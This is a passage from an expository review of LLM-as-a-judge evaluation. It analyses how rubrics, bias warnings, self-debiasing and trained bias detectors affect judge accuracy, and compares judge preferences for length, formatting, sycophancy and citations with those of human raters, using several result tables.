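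A more detailed prompt can also change how strict a judge is without making it more accurate. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models decide whether answers to 600 questions were correct. Detailed prompts reduced leniency by 28.9 percentage points but rarely affected accuracy. This can happen if, for example, stricter judges stop accepting some wrong answers but start rejecting a similar number of right ones.

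### Effects of a rubric's numbering and wording

The numbers attached to a rubric's levels can act as an unwritten criterion. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reverses the numbering but keeps the descriptions, so if 5 meant excellent and 1 meant poor, 1 now means excellent. If a judge followed the descriptions, its scores under the two numberings should match, apart from random variation, once the reversed scores are converted back to the original scale.

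Agreement often fell by more than random variation would explain. GPT-4o-mini had the largest drop of any judge on three benchmarks, and Gemma 4 31B consistently had the largest among the open models. These judges apparently still associated high numbers with good answers to some extent, despite the written definitions. The drops were smallest on JudgeBench. This is consistent with numbering having less influence when the criterion determines the verdict, but the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

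Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a classifier on the text of criteria from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians. The classifier never saw the answers, but it predicted better than chance whether a judge would mark a criterion as met. This does not by itself show bias, because even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criteria. For example, a criterion that demands a specific drug and the correct starting dose is harder to meet than one that asks for a polite reply.

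Two further tests checked whether the judge's verdict changed when either the answer or the criterion was reversed. In the first, another model took an answer written to satisfy a criterion and rewrote it to violate that criterion. The verdict changed as expected in 37.7% of 493 pairs. The second test reversed the criterion instead, and the verdict reversed in 16.8% of cases for answers by Gemma and 32.2% for answers by Llama.

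The low rates for reversed criteria are partly ambiguous, because an answer can fail two opposite-sounding criteria. An answer that never mentions a dose fails both a criterion that requires the correct dose and one that requires an incorrect dose, so a judge that rejects it both times has made no mistake. Reversed answers should be a cleaner test, but a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote them and may not always have produced what the researchers wanted. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, is also small and old, so the rates are weak evidence of how current judges respond to their criteria.

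### Tie-breaking, overriding and the missing answer key

When a guideline lists criteria without weights, a judge that seems to override it is usually breaking a tie, in the broad sense of settling a trade-off the guideline leaves open. For example, a guideline that lists both accuracy and friendliness does not forbid preferring a friendly answer with one error to a correct but sarcastic one, though that choice is questionable. But a judge does override the guideline if it rewards generic introductions when the style criterion lists them as a fault.

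TradeoffBench shows the clearest case of judges overriding a written guideline, because the prompt prescribed a response and explicitly banned the rule that the judges followed. That failure nearly disappeared with reasoning. GPT-6.1 Sol's unstated trade-offs are another case of tie-breaking, since its prompt left the choice open, and better reasoning cannot supply a priority that was never written down.

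An answer key leaves little room for either effect, but a guideline that only names the deciding criterion leaves more. Yin and colleagues told their judges to pick the factually correct answer, a criterion that in principle decides every pair. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the wrong answer in 106 of 500 pairs when that answer had fake citations. Lin's judges could compare each answer with the official one, whereas Claude had to determine the correct answer without a key.

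An auditor could test how many of those errors are true overriding by combining the two designs and giving the judge the same pairs with the official answer added to the prompt. Errors that disappeared would have come from uncertainty about the facts, with the citation deciding between answers the judge could not otherwise tell apart. If the judge still chose the cited answer despite having the correct one, the citation would have outweighed a criterion the judge was able to apply.

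## Whether telling the judge to ignore a cue works

The easiest way to counter an unwritten criterion is to tell the judge in the prompt to ignore it. The default pairwise prompt of Zheng and colleagues already tells the judge to disregard the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants, yet they still measured order effects in 2023. Telling Claude-v1 not to favour a name was not enough, but renaming the assistants helped.

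These results show that the instructions were insufficient, but they may still have had some effect. Measuring that effect would require running the same test without the instructions, which the position-bias experiment did not include. The prompt is also ambiguous about length, because it tells the judge to ignore length but lists "level of detail" as a criterion.

### Warning the judge in advance

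Yin and colleagues ran the main test comparing judges with and without a warning about a specific bias. Their standard prompt includes a general request to avoid bias. The bias-aware prompt replaces that request with a description of one bias and advice on resisting it. For example, the warning about authority explains that fake citations and academic jargon do not make an answer more correct, and that a casual or unsure answer may still be right.

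The table shows the percentage of right choices with the standard prompt and with the warning, and the change in percentage points. For order, it instead shows how often the judge chose the same answer in both orders. In the majority-opinion test, the judge reads a false statement that 90% of people prefer the worse answer. In the emotional-tone test, the right answer sounds sad or frustrated and the wrong ones sound cheerful.

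| Cue | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake citations | 78.8 → 90.6 (+11.8) | 71.2 → 82.8 (+11.6) | 51.0 → 74.8 (+23.8) |
| Confident tone | 99.0 → 99.0 (0.0) | 92.4 → 96.0 (+3.6) | 92.8 → 96.4 (+3.6) |
| Majority opinion | 95.4 → 96.8 (+1.4) | 88.4 → 89.0 (+0.6) | 90.2 → 95.8 (+5.6) |
| Emotional tone | 86.4 → 90.8 (+4.4) | 86.2 → 86.0 (−0.2) | 78.9 → 81.2 (+2.3) |
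| Length | 94.0 → 95.2 (+1.2) | 95.0 → 94.4 (−0.6) | 76.4 → 75.4 (−1.0) |
| Formatting | 97.6 → 96.8 (−0.8) | 95.2 → 94.6 (−0.6) | 91.2 → 90.8 (−0.4) |
| Order | 87.4 → 85.6 (−1.8) | 80.0 → 83.9 (+3.9) | 83.7 → 86.4 (+2.7) |

With bias-aware prompting, 13 of the 21 results rose, seven fell and one stayed the same, despite the "consistent improvements" claimed in the paper's abstract. Only the warning about citations produced a large gain in all three judges.

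Many of the other changes are too small to interpret. With 500 pairs, a change of one percentage point is five verdicts. Even five verdicts all moving in the same direction would not be statistically significant, because five coin tosses all land the same way one time in 16. None of the three changes for formatting is therefore significant, nor are the changes for length in gpt-oss-120b and Gemma. Claude's gain of 1.2 points on length is six verdicts, which would be significant only if no verdict moved the other way. Yin and colleagues also report two results that differ by 0.8 points for what appears to be the same self-debiasing test of order.

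Larger changes can be compared with the standard error of a difference between two proportions:

standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/500 + p₂(1 − p₂)/500]

For Claude and fake citations, p₁ = 0.788 and p₂ = 0.906, so the standard error is 0.022 and the gain is about five standard errors. The other two gains for citations are over four and about eight standard errors. This test is rough and probably too strict, because it treats the two conditions as separate samples although both used the same pairs. Even so, four more gains exceed two standard errors: confident tone for gpt-oss-120b and Gemma, majority opinion for Gemma, and emotional tone for Claude. None of the declines exceeds two standard errors, and neither do the changes for order.

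The warnings about order and majority opinion changed more of the prompt than the paper's description suggests. According to the appendix, the standard prompt asks only which answer is correct, while these two warnings also tell the judge to consider instruction-following, helpfulness and level of detail. Some of the change in their results may come from the added criteria.

### Having the judge criticise its verdict

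Self-debiasing looks for bias after the judge has chosen. It works in three steps:

1. The judge gives a verdict under the standard prompt.
2. The same model receives the question, the answers, the verdict without any reasons, and a description of one bias. It reasons step by step about whether the bias influenced the verdict, and ends with yes or no. The prompt tells it to answer no in ambiguous cases.
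3. The judge reads the question and answers again, together with its first verdict and the criticism, and makes a final choice.

This improved 20 of the 21 results. Gemma's result on length improved the most, from 76.4% to 91.6%, where the warning had made no difference. Only gpt-oss-120b's result on order got worse, falling from 80.0% to 78.2%.

Fake citations are the only cue for which the warning worked better than self-debiasing in all three judges. The warning corrected 62 of Claude's 106 errors, while self-debiasing corrected 28. The final accuracies imply that the warning also turned about three right verdicts into wrong ones, while self-debiasing didn't turn any.

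Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to the second step, where the critic has to decide whether a bias influenced the verdict. A wrong verdict can have a cause other than bias. In the example about Andrew Wakefield's vaccine paper, the critic correctly noted that the research was fraudulent, but also that the answer citing the paper addressed the question more directly. It concluded that the judge might have chosen that answer for its relevance and reported no bias, so the wrong verdict stood. A warning avoids this problem because it applies while the judge is still deciding which answer is true.

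Part of the benefit of self-debiasing may come from thinking again, because the standard prompt forbids explanations while the second step requires written reasoning about the answers. The study has no control that asks the judge to check its answer without mentioning bias. One version asks the critic to look for "any systematic bias" without saying which kinds exist. For Claude, this version gained only 0.8 points on length and 2.0 on citations, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 when the prompt named the bias, though it did slightly better than the specific prompt on order and emotional tone. Another version, which listed all seven biases without identifying the relevant one, gained 3.8 points on length and 5.6 on citations. Yin and colleagues conclude that a general self-critique is nearly as effective as a specific one, but for length and citations this is true only of the version that listed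 the biases.

The critic might also have been more lenient with a verdict it recognised as its own. To test this, the researchers told Claude in some runs that a different model had made the first judgment. Accuracy changed by at most 0.8 points, so this seems to have made little difference.

### External bias detectors

Self-debiasing adapts an earlier method in which a separate model criticises the judge's verdict. A larger reasoning model wrote about 1,670 analyses of possibly biased verdicts, and Yang and colleagues, who created the mathematics pairs with the working removed, trained small models on them to detect bias. The detector reads the question, the answers and the verdict, then writes an analysis and a label. If it labels the verdict biased, the judge reads the analysis and reconsiders. The process repeats, up to a limit, until the detector finds no bias.

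They also tested an explicit warning with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, and it had almost no effect. Accuracy rose from 56.2% to 57.6% on length and from 65.6% to 66.4% on majority opinion, but fell from 86.1% to 85.6% on emotional tone. The judge was right in both orders on 55.8% of pairs, up from 53.4%. With the detector, accuracy was 94.0% on length, 71.0% on majority opinion and 90.0% on emotional tone, and the judge was right in both orders on 61.4% of pairs.

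Telling the judge only that its verdict was biased did not help much either. On the length pairs, GPT-4o scored 71.6% alone, 76.4% after receiving only the detector's label and 91.2% after receiving the full analysis. The analysis compares the two answers in detail, so it may help the judge find the right one whether or not a bias caused the error.

Results for Llama 3.1 8B suggest that the detector does more than remove a bias. With its help, the judge's accuracy on the length pairs, where the right answer was stripped to a bare number, rose from 20.2% to 92.0%. But the judge was right on both the stripped and the original version of a pair only 44.0% of the time. Since it got 8.0% of the stripped pairs wrong, it was right on at most 52% of the originals. It therefore did much better when the right answer was a bare number than when both answers showed their working. The detector may have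 solved the problems itself, or it may have learned that the short answer is right, which was true of every length pair. Yang and colleagues observed the latter in a detector they trained only on labels, without written reasoning.

The next table shows how self-debiasing and the eight-billion-parameter detector changed the three newer judges' results, in percentage points relative to the standard prompt.

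| Cue | Claude, self | Claude, detector | gpt-oss, self | gpt-oss, detector | Gemma, self | Gemma, detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake citations | +5.6 | +2.4 | +11.2 | +6.4 | +14.6 | +10.8 |
| Confident tone | +0.4 | 0.0 | +3.8 | −1.0 | +3.4 | −1.2 |
| Majority opinion | +2.0 | +1.0 | +4.4 | +3.0 | +6.0 | +2.4 |
| Emotional tone | +3.4 | +1.2 | +3.2 | +2.0 | +3.6 | +3.4 |
| Length | +4.6 | +3.8 | +0.8 | +2.2 | +15.2 | +13.0 |
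| Formatting | +0.8 | −2.6 | +2.0 | −1.2 | +4.4 | −2.6 |
| Order | +4.4 | −5.4 | −1.8 | −3.8 | +4.1 | −23.3 |

Yin and colleagues emphasise that the detector lowered five of the nine results for citations, confidence and formatting, none of which were in its training data. But it failed worst on order, which was in its training data. The detector may give different advice when the answers swap places, and a judge that follows this advice will contradict itself. The detector's mistakes can also do more harm to judges that are already fairly consistent. Developers who can change the judge's parameters can instead train the judge itself on pairs altered in order, length and formatting, as Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) do in *FairJudge*.

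### Warnings and reasoning models

In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges with built-in reasoning notice irrelevant cues without help. They compared DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model that learned from it with GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. They added false claims that most people or an expert favoured a wrong answer. One dataset contained pairs of answers with a preferred choice, and the other contained chemistry questions with ten options.

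The study compared three remedies. A warning told the judge to resist popular opinion, check expert claims, consider all positions equally and ignore irrelevant details. A self-reflection prompt asked the judge to check its own reasoning for bias, without naming a specific bias. The third gave the judge five worked examples of resisting the relevant bias. The table shows average accuracy over the five judges.

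| Cue and questions | No cue | Cue added | With warning | With self-reflection | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority claim, preference pairs | 64% | 47% | 66% | 57% | 74% |
| Majority claim, chemistry | 50% | 50% | 48% | 58% | 54% |
| Authority claim, preference pairs | 65% | 64% | 66% | 65% | 78% |
| Authority claim, chemistry | 55% | 39% | 53% | 55% | 51% |

The warning's gains range from −2 to +19 points, mostly because the cue did more harm in some rows than in others, as the first two columns show. Where the cue lowered accuracy, by 17 and 16 points, the warning recovered almost all of the loss. In the other two rows, the cue did little or no harm on average, so there was almost nothing to recover.

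The majority claim lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on preference pairs from 63% to 50%, and the warning raised it to 68%. On chemistry, the authority claim lowered its accuracy from 91% to 78%, and the warning raised it to 85%. The same warning barely affected position bias. On preference pairs, average accuracy went from 70% to 68% when the right answer came first and stayed at 74% when it came second.

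A warning also covers only the cues its author thought of. Wang and colleagues found that the DeepSeek models favoured the later answer more when the phrase "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" appeared between the two answers. Few evaluators would have thought to warn a judge about that phrase.

### Ignoring a cue or avoiding it

A judge that ignores citations should treat an answer the same with or without one. A judge that has become suspicious of citations will reject good answers that have them. Telling these apart requires putting the cue on the right answer in some pairs and on the wrong answer in others:

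cue effect = (accuracy with the cue on the right answer) − (accuracy with the cue on the wrong answer)

The effect is zero if the judge ignores the cue, and negative if it avoids it. Some invented figures show the difference:

| Judge | Citation on right answer | Citation on wrong answer | Cue effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 95% | 79% | +16 |
| After the warning, ignores citations | 91% | 91% | 0 |
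| After the warning, avoids citations | 78% | 91% | −13 |

Yin and colleagues measured only the middle column of figures, because their citations always supported the wrong answer. A warning that led the judge to reject every cited answer would have scored 100%. Their tests of tone, length and formatting have the same limitation. The citation warning reversed few right verdicts, so it did little harm on these pairs, but this result doesn't show how it would affect pairs in which the right answer has a genuine reference.

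Results from Wang and colleagues suggest that worked examples can cause overcorrection. If the examples only taught judges to ignore a claim, accuracy should return to its level without the claim, which ranged from 63% to 71% across experiments on the preference pairs. The warning brought accuracy to 66% for both kinds of claim, within that range, but the examples raised it above the range, to 74% and 78%.

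In the published examples, the popular or expert-endorsed option is always wrong, so a judge could learn to reject whichever answer has the endorsement. With two answers, this rule always finds the right one. With ten chemistry options, it eliminates only one wrong answer, and the examples brought accuracy only to about what it was when no option was endorsed. The possibility that judges learn this rule is inferred from averages, and pairs in which the right answer has the endorsement would test it directly.

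Judges may be less likely to choose an endorsed answer even without a warning. On another preference dataset, adding authority claims to wrong answers raised judges' average accuracy from 66% to 74%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the claim makes judges check more closely, but accuracy would also rise if judges simply avoided answers with such claims.

### Combining a rubric, reasoning and swapping

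The main strategies Soumik tested try to improve judgments in general, with a five-criterion rubric, a request for step-by-step reasoning, the swap procedure, or all three together. None of them tells the judge to ignore a particular cue. The table shows how often each judge matched the human label on 400 MT-Bench pairs.

| Judge | Minimal prompt | Rubric | Reasoning | Swapping | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
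| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 58.8% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 68.2% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 68.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 66.5% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 66.7% | 65.5% |

The combination raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5 points. It corrected 69 verdicts and made 23 correct ones wrong. Claude's agreement started well below that of the other models, and most of its gain seems to come from reasoning, which added about seven points by itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 7.5 points, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed.

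The strategy increased agreement with people, but on the controlled pairs described earlier, it did not make Claude less sensitive to length or Markdown. A developer who used agreement to check whether the prompt had reduced bias would have wrongly concluded that it had.

The best strategy also depends on the material. On LLMBar, where the worse answer has superficial appeal, reasoning alone raised Claude's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%, while the combination raised it only to 78.0%. The combination lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5% and GPT-4o's from 73.4% to 65.3%. The ties created by swapping are partly responsible.

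Soumik recommends telling judges to disregard formatting as an alternative to converting answers to a common format, but he did not test this instruction. Yin and colleagues tested formatting warnings and found no measurable effect, but their judges were already right on at least 91% of those pairs. Neither study tested whether such a warning would weaken a preference for Markdown when two answers are equally good.

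### Why a warning may help with some cues and not others

Yin and colleagues hypothesise that judges already have knowledge of these biases but do not apply it until a prompt draws attention to it. This would explain why adding a sentence or two to the prompt can have a large effect, but not why the effect varies so much. The explanations below are conjecture, because no experiment covered here was designed to distinguish between them.

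Whether a warning helps depends partly on how much room the judge has to improve. Claude was right on 99.0% of the confidence pairs before any warning, so it could hardly improve. A lack of room cannot explain Gemma's result on length, where it started at 76.4% and the warning made no difference.

A warning may work best when the judge can ignore a specific part of the text and still have something to evaluate. In the phone-charging example, a judge that ignores the citation can still check the claim against general knowledge. In the length pairs, the right answer is a bare number, and a warning that long answers can be wrong does not show which number is correct, so the judge has to solve the problem. Self-debiasing may have helped Gemma because it gave the model another chance to do so.

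Warnings may also differ in how much new information they give the judge. A judge normally has some reason to trust citations, so the authority warning that they may be fake in this task could be new information. The length warning, that a longer answer is not necessarily right, presumably adds little for a model that can do school mathematics.

Order is a different problem because the judge has no phrase to discount. If two answers seem equally good and the prompt forbids a tie, the judge still has to choose, and a warning gives it no better basis for doing so. The warning used by Yin and colleagues describes only a preference for the first answer and tells the judge to reconsider if it leans towards that answer by default. Some judges favour the second answer, and this advice could strengthen their preference.

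The explanation for length would be easy to test by having Gemma solve each mathematics problem before it sees the two answers, with a prompt that doesn't mention length or bias. If its accuracy rose to about 92%, as it did with self-debiasing, then self-debiasing would have helped more by making Gemma check the mathematics than by making it resist a preference for long answers.

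## How judges compare with human raters

A judge may copy, amplify or depart from human preferences. If people choose the answer with a list in 60% of pairs, a judge that chooses it in about 60% copies their preference. One that chooses it in 90% seems to amplify the preference, and one that chooses it in 40% departs from it.

A judge can choose one model's stories more often than readers do without preferring them more strongly. Suppose that in every pair of stories, 55% of readers prefer the one by model X. A judge that always correctly predicts which story most readers prefer would choose model X's story in 100% of pairs, and so would look far more biased than the readers.

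This problem complicates a result in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), which compares stories by models with and without built-in reasoning. The language-model judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs, while people preferred it in 55.2%. Individual readers differed widely, so a single verdict per pair could not reflect all of their disagreement.

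The judge also gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, with a correlation of −0.70 for engagement. Sentence length cannot explain its whole preference for the reasoning model, because the judge chose that model in 19 of 20 DeepSeek pairs, where sentence length barely differed. An earlier version of *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* reports that people also tended to prefer shorter sentences (r = −0.59). The two correlations suggest that the judge and people lean the same way, but they measure different things and so do not show whose preference is stronger.

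It would be fairer to compare the judge's probability for each answer with the share of people who chose it. Comparing the judge with the majority of several raters also helps, because both sides then give one verdict per pair of answers.

### Length and formatting

Early judges preferred long answers and lists about as often as people did. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework that uses language models to simulate human raters, reports that people preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and the simulated raters 64%. People preferred answers with lists 69% of the time and the simulated raters 63%. The answers in each pair were not matched for quality, so some of the longer ones were probably better.

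*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compares human and GPT-4 judgments of three styles of answer to the AlpacaEval questions. The table shows how often each style beat the benchmark's usual reference answer, along with the length-controlled win rate.

| Style of answer | People | GPT-4 as judge | GPT-4, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
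| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Written for higher quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

GPT-4 preferred detailed answers to concise ones about as strongly as people did. Detailed answers led by 50.8 percentage points with people and 49.9 with GPT-4. The length correction reduced the lead with GPT-4 to 19.0 points, so it removed most of a preference that people shared.

The correction is meant for comparing answers of equal length, though, and the paper's own method, AdapAlpaca, provides a closer check because it compares each answer with a reference of similar length. Human raters then gave the concise style a win rate of 29.6% and the detailed style 56.0%, a lead of 26.5 points. The corrected lead of 19.0 points is closer to this than GPT-4's raw lead is. The raw rate is better for finding out which answers people choose, and the corrected rate is better for comparing answers of equal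 length.

Users also respond to formatting when they vote. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses Compar:IA, a French government-backed website where people compare two anonymous answers. Of the surface features it examines, bold type and varied vocabulary had the most stable association with votes. Many of the associations for formatting, length and language overlapped, so a study that measured only length could mistake another feature's effect for an effect of length. LMArena, the successor to Chatbot Arena, has had a similar problem, and researchers added length and Markdown to its ranking model in 2024 to adjust for them.

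Soumik provides one of the few direct comparisons between judges and humans on controlled formatting pairs. He and a volunteer annotated 30 pairs and chose the Markdown version 57% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83% and Llama 3.3 70B 73%. GPT-4o was close to the human figure, at 53%.

This suggests that four of the five judges amplify a weak human preference, but the human sample is tiny. One rater chose Markdown in 63% of pairs and the other in 50%, and they agreed on only 53%, which is close to chance. Soumik excluded a third rater, who had picked "Response 1" every time. The human raters saw rendered headings and bold type, whereas the judges received Markdown's symbols. The judges' figures apparently come from the original pairs, which always put Markdown first, so a preference for the first response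 may have raised some of them.

### Five features on controlled pairs

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran a larger comparison with 100 controlled pairs for each of five features:

- length
- structure, such as a list instead of prose
- jargon
- sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user and validating their opinion
- vagueness, which means making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones

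GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to strengthen one feature, and then rewrote the result to weaken that feature. Each pair consists of the two rewrites, because comparing the stronger version with the original would have mixed the effect of the feature with the side effects of rewriting.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Paid workers from the recruitment site Prolific judged all but the vagueness pairs, which Bharadwaj and colleagues judged themselves because the questions required knowledge of language research. The model judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their prompt asked which response was better without listing any criteria, so the results show the models' default preferences but not whether they would override a guideline.

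The judges chose the sycophantic answer in about 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for the human majority. This is the study's clearest departure from human ratings, since people as a group had no preference for the judges to exaggerate. One sycophantic answer to a question about exercise includes the phrase "absolutely right to ask" and praises the question as insightful. The judges also preferred vague answers more often than people did, and they disagreed with people most about length and vagueness.

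The study also tested four reward models, all trained on the Skywork collection of preference data. The models chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, about the same as people did. They chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9% for people. Their overall preference for sycophancy was close to the human one.

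Bharadwaj and colleagues define miscalibration as the share of pairs on which a model and the human majority choose different versions. It averaged 39.4% for the reward models. A model can choose one kind of version as often as people do and still disagree with them on many pairs. This happened with sycophancy, where miscalibration was 40.6%. If people and a model each choose the sycophantic version half the time but for unrelated reasons, they will disagree on about half the pairs.

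Some of the disagreement comes from uncertainty in the human verdicts. The published agreement rates imply that, where there was a majority, all three raters agreed on 57% of the vagueness pairs but only 22% of the sycophancy pairs and 16% of the length pairs. Three coin tosses would match 25% of the time, although raters could also call a tie, which makes unanimity rarer. A second panel might therefore have reversed many of the majority verdicts. Without one, there is no way to know how much of the 39.4% reflects a difference between models and people.

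### Why the natural and controlled results differ

Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how the difference in each feature between two answers correlated with which answer was chosen. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's. Neither figure covers the three language-model judges.

The human figure of −0.12 is an average over all five features, so it is compatible with the preference for structure in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, the structured answer was the preferred one in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer was structured. People liked structure even more on the controlled pairs, but their dislike of added length and jargon helped pull the average below zero.

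Jargon is the feature on which the two kinds of data disagree. In the training sample, when only one answer had jargon, it was labelled the better answer 54.4% of the time, but people chose the jargon version in only 20.9% of the controlled pairs. In natural answers, technical terms may come with expertise or suit a technical question. The controlled pairs have the terms without that benefit. Some rewrites were also extreme, such as changing "healthy blood pressure" to "hemodynamic homeostasis". Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature makes people notice it more.

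Tests can also disagree about formatting. Soumik's raters chose Markdown far less often than the Prolific workers chose structured answers. Asking a model to make an answer "more structured" may reorganise the ideas as well as the layout, which would give readers a better reason to prefer it. The difference might also arise because Soumik had only two raters.

### Confident tone and citations

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that confident wording misled human raters. The researchers told models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, then had crowd workers mark errors in the answers without seeing those instructions. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer sounded assertive.

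Factual accuracy also had little influence on overall ratings. Hosking and colleagues had one group of workers score answers from 1 to 5 and another mark ten types of error, then used a regression to predict the scores from the errors. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, while a factual error had a much smaller effect. Quality ratings correlated with assertiveness at 0.68, though this may be partly because better answers sound more assured.

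Newer judges may be less easily misled by tone than these crowd workers. In the test by Yin and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 almost always chose the right answer even though the wrong one sounded certain. The two studies are not directly comparable, because the crowd workers had to find errors in summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, while Claude chose between two answers to questions about common misconceptions. A direct test would give people and judges the same pairs of answers.

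Citations allow a closer comparison. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, had four open models judge 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions for which researchers had already recorded a preference. Every answer contained citations. A regression estimated the effect of several features at once, including the number of citations and their diversity, which is calculated as:

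diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. Eight citations to one source score 0, while eight spread evenly over four sources score 2.

The researchers preferred answers with more diverse citations but fewer of them. One standard deviation more diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while one standard deviation more citations lowered it by 3.5 points. With the judges, more diversity raised the chance by 5.2 to 7.5 points. The effect of more citations ranged from a 12.8-point drop for Skywork-Critic-70B to no significant effect for Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-30B.

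The judges therefore seem to favor diverse sources more strongly than the human raters do, but they differ in how they respond to the number of citations. Random variation in human votes shrinks the human effects and could account for some of the gap. The researchers could also open the cited sources, while the judges had only the text of the answers. A judge that rewards diverse citations without seeing the sources may be rewarding the appearance of thorough research. This criterion is partly written, because the prompt asked for "appropriate use of citations".

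Gemma and Qwen strongly preferred longer answers, whereas the researchers had no significant preference on length. Adding an instruction against length bias changed at most 3% of each judge's verdicts, and length warnings had a weak effect in other tests too.

### Differences that researchers did not specify in advance

Testing only known cues can miss other differences in taste between judges and people. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) searched for such differences automatically in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*. They converted the answers in 27,734 pairs into lists of numbers and trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between the two answers. They then had a language model describe each difference in words, and estimated how it affected the choices of people and three judges, holding length constant.

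GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed with people on roughly 70% of pairs. All three favoured answers about concrete structures and measurable processes, while people leaned towards flexibility and accepting uncertainty. GPT-5.1 and Claude also favoured answers that fulfilled harmful or inappropriate requests about six percentage points less than people did. A developer might well want this difference, because a user who makes a harmful request may vote for the model that complies.

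On Reddit questions about academic life and legal problems, GPT-5.1 agreed with users' votes only about 30% of the time. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that people preferred shorter, more informal academic advice, while GPT-5.1 preferred longer, more formal advice. But 30% is far below the 50% expected from random choices between two answers. If the human labels were accidentally reversed, the true agreement would be about 70%, the same as on the other data. A reversal would also make it less surprising that users seemed to rate automated bot replies highly. This is only a suspicion, but it should be checked before anyone treats the Reddit results as evidence that people and GPT-5.1 have opposite tastes.

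People and judges can also notice the same qualities but weigh them differently. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), both groups found answer A warmer and more persuasive and answer B more direct. The models preferred A by 15 votes to 6, while people preferred B by 4 votes to 3. One person changing sides would have reversed the human result, so this case does not establish a general difference.

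### Whether judges inherit cues from human preferences

Developers train many chat models on human preferences, and Zheng and colleagues credited this training for the close agreement between early judges and people. The same training could teach judges to reward surface cues. Zhang and colleagues showed that adding a small set of examples to the preference data gave a nearly neutral reward model a strong preference for lists.

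The results on structure and jargon fit this explanation. The Skywork labels favoured both features. On controlled pairs, reward models trained on those labels chose jargon much more often than people did. People chose structure just as often as the reward models did, so the models' preference for it may accurately reflect human taste.

The reward models' preferences for length and vagueness are harder to trace to the training labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that people preferred the shorter version in controlled pairs, while the reward models preferred the longer one. Length had about the same correlation with the labels in the training sample as with people's choices on those pairs. Vagueness shows a similar pattern. A simple bias in the labels toward length or vagueness therefore cannot explain either preference, although a combination of features might.

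The preference may instead come from pretraining text. Long explanations are often thorough, so a model could learn to associate length with quality without training on human votes. Another possible explanation is that judges favour text that resembles their own output, and chat models often write long, agreeable answers. This could help explain why the judges favoured sycophancy so much more than people did, but nobody has tested it on these pairs.

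The labels may also not all come from people. The Skywork collection includes OffsetBias, which contains pairs written by language models. If models helped create or label the training data, a reward model could learn a preference from them instead of from people.

The evidence suggests that judges' preferences for different cues have different causes. Preference data is a plausible source of their preference for lists and jargon, but their preference for length, vagueness and sycophancy needs some further explanation. Developers of commercial judges rarely publish their preference data, so outsiders cannot trace a judge's bias to particular labels. They could instead train copies of the same open model on data that differs only in how often the labels favour one cue. If a preference remained when the labels were neutral, it would probably have come from earlier training.

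### Retraining on counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models by retraining them. They took training pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. The originally preferred answer remained the winner, so each new example taught the model that an answer with the feature could lose. Each feature required 500 to 1,000 new examples.

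Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between model and human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. The table shows the effect on each feature in percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval for the change in miscalibration.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval |
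|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

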